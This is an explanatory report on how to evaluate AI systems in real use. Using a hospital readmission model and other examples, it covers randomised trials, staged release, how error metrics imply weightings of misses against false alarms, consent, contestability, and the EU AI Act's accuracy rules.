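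To learn whether the model helps patients, the hospital has to compare outcomes with and without it. Comparing patients before and after installation is inexpensive but unreliable, since other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best experiment. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Randomising caregivers instead of patients avoids asking a doctor to use the model for one patient and forget about it for the next.

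Such trials need many patients. Suppose the hospital hopes to reduce returns from 12% to 9%. If it could randomise individual patients, it would need about 1,600 in each half of the trial for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Patients on the same ward have similar outcomes, however, so randomising whole wards multiplies the number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same ward. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 5. The trial then needs around 8,100 patients, or 41 wards, in each half. Few hospitals could run it alone, though several that use the same model could share the work.

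Running the trial at several hospitals also makes its results more widely applicable. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 FDA-approved medical AI devices, 93 of which had not been assessed at more than one site. Of those, 54 were high-risk.

Experiments in real conditions can hurt people. Gupta and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which drew wide criticism for crashes during tests of its autonomous driving systems on public roads in California. Other drivers had no practical way to opt out. The researchers also point out that two tests can have the same expected harm but distribute it very differently. A trial that exposed only a city's poorest wards to an unproven model would be hard to defend, even if its total risk were no higher than that of a citywide trial.

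### Staged release and monitoring

Staged release limits the number of people exposed to a fault. The hospital might start with one ward, expand to five and then include the rest, provided each stage meets conditions set in advance. Early stages tend to reveal frequent problems, such as alerts that reach the wrong nurse, but often miss rare ones. If 300 patients pass through the first stage without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 patients seriously harmed among the next 10,000.

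After release, the hospital needs to keep monitoring the model, because patients, treatments and the model's software all change. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance. That measure can't show whether a model helps patients, since it rose in the harmful radiotherapy example and fell in the helpful home-visit example. The hospital should therefore also track who receives treatment and how those patients fare, separately for groups that may have had worse care in the past. An expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* warned that widespread use of such models could further marginalise people who already have poor access to treatment.

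Outside reviewers can check whether an organisation tests its system in the conditions of its use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review that covers how people design, build and use a system as well as its results. The reviewers interview everyone from managers to affected communities, compare the organisation's work with a list of good practices and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each system. They have not yet shown that organisations with better procedures get better outcomes.

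Monitoring becomes harder once every ward uses the model, because no unaffected patients remain for comparison. The hospital could hide the scores on a few randomly chosen wards and change which wards every few months. This would preserve a fair comparison and give developers some outcomes for retraining that the model had not influenced. But if the model works, patients on those wards miss a benefit, so hiding the scores becomes harder to justify as evidence of a benefit accumulates.

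## Value judgements that test data cannot settle

Suppose a randomised trial shows that the hospital's model lowers the share of patients who return from 12% to 9%. The hospital still has to decide whether the reduction is worth the false alarms, and whether it may use patients' records without asking them. These are normative judgements, about what is acceptable, fair or owed to people. On the verdict reading, a good enough score would settle them. Hutchinson and colleagues describe six assumptions that lead an evaluator to replace the question "is this model fit for use?" with the much narrower "how accurate is it?"

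### Six steps from fitness for use to accuracy

Their example is an app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantry. An evaluator who has to decide whether to release it wants to understand both the model and its "ecosystem", the people and systems around it. Hutchinson and colleagues write this goal as Understand(Model + Ecosystem). Each assumption then replaces the expression with a simpler one. Below, X is the photograph, Y the correct product and Ŷ the model's prediction. Small letters stand for single cases, and a prime (′) marks the test data:

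| Assumption | The goal becomes | A question it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Utility(Model + Ecosystem) | Did the developers obtain their photographs ethically? |
| Abstraction from context | Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) | Can the user ask a person when the model is unsure? |
| Neglect of inputs | Utility(Ŷ, Y) | Does the app fail more often on foods for people with medical conditions? |
| Quantifiability | E[Utility(ŷ, y)] | What is greater independence worth to a blind user? |
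| Equivalent failures | P(ŷ = y) | Did the error hide an allergen? |
| Valid test data | P(ŷ′ = y′) | Do the test photographs resemble those that blind people take? |

Consequentialism is the view that only consequences make an action good or bad, so an evaluator who adopts it has no reason to ask how the developers built the app. The second step reduces the app's surroundings to photographs and correct answers, which leaves out any effect on shopping, such as users switching to brands that the app recognises. After the third step, the evaluator no longer looks at what each photograph showed, so they cannot break down the results by type of food.

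Quantifiability assumes that one number can express the effect on each person and that averaging these numbers across people makes sense. Even calculating the average requires choosing how to weight it. Suppose one user takes 500 photographs and the app gets 96% of them right, while five others take 20 each and it gets 60% of theirs right. Accuracy is 90% if every photograph counts equally and 66% if every user does.

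The fifth step scores each answer as right or wrong, so confusing two shapes of pasta counts as much as confusing a sauce that contains nuts with one that doesn't. The last step uses accuracy on the test photographs to estimate accuracy in people's kitchens.

The chain is a sketch rather than a derivation, since nobody has defined "Understand" as a function, but it still helps to check which assumptions a better evaluation has dropped. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients no longer relies on someone else's test data. One that reports results by subgroup no longer ignores the inputs, and a randomised trial restores much of the context. But a trial still judges the model only by its measured outcomes. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that evaluators can't avoid every assumption, and ask them to state and examine the ones they make.

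### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

The assumption of equivalent failures is the easiest to replace, because an evaluator can give each kind of error its own cost. Suppose the hospital tests three models on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 return. Model H has the same results as the model in the first confusion matrix of this report:

| | Model G | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|---|
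| Missed returns | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 50 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average of recall and specificity | 69% | 82% | 87% |
| Total cost if a miss costs half a false alarm | 50 | 65 | 155 |
| Total cost if a miss costs ten false alarms | 620 | 350 | 250 |

If r is the cost of a missed return, measured in false alarms, the total cost is

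r · (missed returns) + (false alarms)

Models G and H are equally accurate. G is better when a miss counts half as much as a false alarm, but H is far better when a miss counts ten times as much. At that ratio, model J has the lowest weighted error, although it is the least accurate of the three. J beats H whenever the ratio, r, is above 5. Ranking the models by accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which sets r at 1.

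A threshold implies a value of r too. Suppose the model's scores are calibrated and right answers cost nothing. Leaving a patient with risk p unflagged has an expected cost of r · p, and flagging the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p. The hospital should therefore flag patients whose risk is above

1 / (1 + r)

When r is 10, the threshold is about 9%. The 20% threshold in an earlier example implies that a missed return is four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody at the hospital ever discussed that ratio.

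The F1 score is harder to interpret. For a given number of true positives, swapping the numbers of missed cases and false alarms leaves it unchanged, which suggests that it treats both errors alike. But flagging a patient who returns also adds a true positive. In this example,

F1 = 2 · (true positives) / (flagged patients + 100)

Flagging one more patient with risk p adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if p is above F1/2. By the threshold rule, this corresponds to

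r = 2/F1 − 1

If a hospital tunes a model's threshold to maximise F1, the weight it gives to a missed patient depends on how good the model is. A miss counts as about 1.2 false alarms for a model with an F1 of 0.9 and as nine for a model with an F1 of 0.2, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

A more general version, the Fβ score, has a parameter, β, for giving recall more weight than precision. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect of β is not proportional. Even a developer who knows the right priorities will struggle to choose β, and an outsider will struggle to infer the priorities from the score.

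The area under the ROC curve includes no explicit weights for misses and false alarms. For a model that only answers yes or no, it equals the average of recall and specificity. In the example, each missed return lowers recall by 1/100 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900, so a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. If only one patient in 1,000 returned, a miss would count as much as 999. The implied weight of a miss depends on how rare the outcome is, which need not reflect how much harm a miss does.

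For a model that outputs a range of scores, AUROC also covers thresholds that no hospital would use. Hutchinson and colleagues consider precision and recall at several thresholds more meaningful to report. Readers who know how common the outcome is can then decide for themselves how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

### Consent, contestability and the basis for a decision

How developers obtained a model's training data is a separate question from how the model's errors affect people. A model trained on records that patients never agreed to share can make the same predictions as one trained with their permission, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two. Such tests also can't show whether the people who labelled the data received fair pay.

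Testing can itself raise the problem of consent. Gupta and colleagues discuss an experiment from January 2012, in which Facebook randomly varied which friends' posts more than 600,000 users saw for a week, without the users' knowledge. Critics objected that some users received a feed expected to make them feel worse. Defenders called this objection an "A/B illusion", in which people object to a random comparison of two policies although they would accept either one if the company applied it to everyone. That is a fair reply to the complaint about harm, but a person could be content with both feeds and still object to being an unwitting research subject. Asking users first would meet this objection, but the results might not hold for everyone, since volunteers may differ from other users.

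People also have claims against an organisation that don't depend on its average results. One is the ability to contest a decision. Suppose a model with 92% accuracy rejects a job application. The applicant may want to know whether another model, just as accurate, would have accepted it. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose to measure this with a conflict ratio. Developers train many models of similar accuracy and count how many give person x each answer:

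c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of models that predict yes and no. If 110 of 200 models reject the applicant and 90 accept, the ratio is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. The rejection then depends heavily on which model the employer happened to use.

The result depends on how developers create the alternative models. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained decision trees on US census survey data to predict whether a person has a job. When they changed only the models' settings and random seeds, they found fewer people with conflicting predictions than when they also resampled the training data. However, their threshold for similar accuracy was generous. The best model was about 78% accurate, and they included models up to ten percentage points worse. An employer could reasonably argue that predictions from a model with 68% accuracy are no reason to doubt those from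 a model with 78%.

A low conflict ratio doesn't make a decision right, because all the models may have learned from the same biased labels. When the ratio is high, the applicant still has no remedy unless someone can review the case and change the decision.

Test data also cannot settle whether a prediction is a proper basis for the decision at all. Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether it is appropriate to base a decision about one person on other people's behaviour. A defendant may accept that 40% of people with his score reoffend and still object that a longer sentence would punish him for what others did, and making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection. The objection is much weaker against the readmission model, because doctors routinely base treatment on how similar patients fared, and a patient can refuse a nurse's visit. The objection would be stronger if the hospital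 used the same score to deny care.

### Can values be written into the test?

An opposing view holds that people can still use measurement here by writing their values into weights and constraints, which testers can then check a system against. In their formula for choosing an evaluation, Gupta and colleagues write the ethical harm as a weighted sum, Σ w_j · E[harm_j], where each w_j is the weight on one ethical value, such as privacy or fairness. A hospital could weight a model's errors in the same way, minimising 10 · (missed returns) + (false alarms) while requiring recall of at least 60% in both the north and the south of the city.

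Some values are easier to express as rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language in which lawyers and ethicists can write requirements of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless…". Software then searches for situations in which the rules conflict. In one example, it finds a conflict between a rule that requires a system to call emergency support within two minutes of a user's fall and a rule that forbids the call when the emergency level is low.

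The researchers added a language model that explains such conflicts and suggests repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each resolved two of four problems within 25 minutes by hand, and all four with the language model's help. The groups are too small to show much about speed, and finding that two rules conflict doesn't determine which should take priority. The tool also can't yet check whether an actual system follows the rules.

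The best argument for explicit weights is that every threshold implies a value of r, whether or not anyone states it, and patients can criticise a published value more easily than one hidden in a software setting.

The main reply is that some harms are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that multiplying one kind of error by a weight assumes that a valid weight exists. In cancer screening, the weight would have to compare a patient's death with the efficiency of the health system, and some people reject that comparison. Hutchinson and colleagues add that harms to under-represented groups may differ in kind from harms to others, and that these groups are less likely to have a member on the team that sets the weights.

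Slightly improving one of two options helps to distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. Suppose the hospital's board can't say which of two models is better. One catches ten more returning patients, and the other doesn't use psychiatric notes that patients shared in confidence. If the board considered the models equally good, catching an eleventh patient should make it prefer the first. If it still can't choose, it did not regard them as equal, and a single weighting of privacy against missed returns would misrepresent its view. A defender of weights can answer that the board has such a weighting but is unsure what it is.

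The board can often act without settling that dispute. If its members agree only that a missed return is between 6 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, model J is the best of the three over the whole range. If they agree only on a range of 3 to 8, they still have to argue about whether to choose H or J. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that evaluators can rank all models from best to worst. A careful comparison on several dimensions may give only a partial order.

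Weights work best for harms of a similar kind, such as a nurse's wasted hour and an avoidable day in hospital. Constraints suit rights better, because a right loses its point if enough convenience to others can outweigh it. Under either approach, people have to choose the weights or limits, so test results alone are not a verdict on the model. A survey of how patients weigh the two errors would be worth doing, but it would not determine whether the hospital should follow the average patient or protect the minority who would suffer most.

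### The EU's "appropriate" level of accuracy

European law leaves this judgement largely to developers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but gives no metric or minimum. The European Commission has explained that accuracy here means how capable a system is of performing the task it was designed for, and that statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of this.

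Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a developer has to make to meet the requirement: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what level to accept. They illustrate these with software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and mention an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two in 1,000 users have melanoma, an app that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate.

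The acceptable level of performance depends on what the software replaces or supplements. The researchers argue that if it replaces regular check-ups by a dermatologist, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. The developer also has to decide whether to compare the software with an average dermatologist or the best one, whether every subgroup must reach the required level, and how to allow for statistical uncertainty.

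The Act does require developers to document some of this. They must justify their metrics and report the expected accuracy, both overall and for "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues read this phrase as support for reporting on individuals, as their conflict ratio would. But a developer could argue that group results are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues also say that their proposal for the organisations using such systems goes beyond current obligations.

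Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A year later, they had published only the quality management standard.

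The accuracy standard also has a new number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the draft on accuracy and robustness prEN 18229-2, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026) lists a draft on transparency under that number. Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as not specific to any sector.

The delay has changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, cites the late standards among the reasons for amending the Act. The high-risk rules now apply on these dates:

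| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Melanoma software would probably fall in the second row, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

A finished standard is unlikely to set a limit on how many melanomas such software may miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to concentrate on procedure, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions and no single limit would suit every use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who follow a standard are presumed to comply with the law only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer could then follow the whole procedure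 and still choose a level of recall that many patients would reject.

### Procedures for reaching a decision

An impact assessment is done before release to identify whom a system could harm and how. Hutchinson and colleagues adapt a questionnaire that Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers wrote in 1995 for evaluating language technology. Its first questions, to be answered before anyone chooses a metric, are whose interests prompted the evaluation, whose perspective it takes and who will use the results. For the readmission model, the answers could differ between a finance department that wants fewer penalties and nurses who want to know which patients to visit.

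Direct evidence that such assessments change decisions about AI is scarce. Gupta and colleagues compare them with reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires US federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their plans before making a final decision, but not to choose the least harmful option. Critics complain that the reviews predict effects poorly, that nobody checks the predictions afterwards and that agencies misuse exemptions to avoid reviews. Others complain that reviews take so long that they delay clean energy projects. These criticisms show that a duty to consider harm can delay projects and still leave the decision unchanged, though they don't measure how often reviews changed plans.

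Medical research has a stronger safeguard. An institutional review board, a committee that judges the ethics of a study, has to approve a clinical trial before it starts. A hospital that wants its impact assessments to affect decisions could likewise give someone outside the project the power to stop a release.

Consultation can reveal harms that are missing from the formula. The hospital may count a false alarm as an hour of a nurse's time, then learn from patients that an unexpected visit feels like surveillance. Hutchinson and colleagues think that even a few comments from affected people can add a great deal to the metrics, though they offer no measurements of this. A few volunteers may not represent other patients, and the hospital can ignore them. Publicity may put more pressure on an organisation than consultation does, as the improvements in facial analysis products after *Gender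 Shades* suggest.

Documented thresholds can affect a decision more directly if the hospital sets them before it sees any results. Suppose the board requires the 95% confidence interval for recall to lie entirely above 80%, and allows at most 200 flagged patients per 1,000 because its nurses cannot handle more. Models G and H fail on recall. Model J caught 90 of 100 returning patients, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%, so it passes on recall. But it flagged 240 patients, so it fails the second condition. The board must now hire more nurses, accept more missed returns or reject all three models, and it must record its reasons. Without thresholds set in advance, it could have chosen the model it preferred and then called that model's results appropriate.

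The hospital could also test whether its assessments change its decisions. Before each assessment, it would record the decision it expects to make, then compare that with the final decision. If the two never differ over several years, either the expected decisions were sound or the assessments are a formality. Outside reviewers could help determine which by re-examining a few cases.
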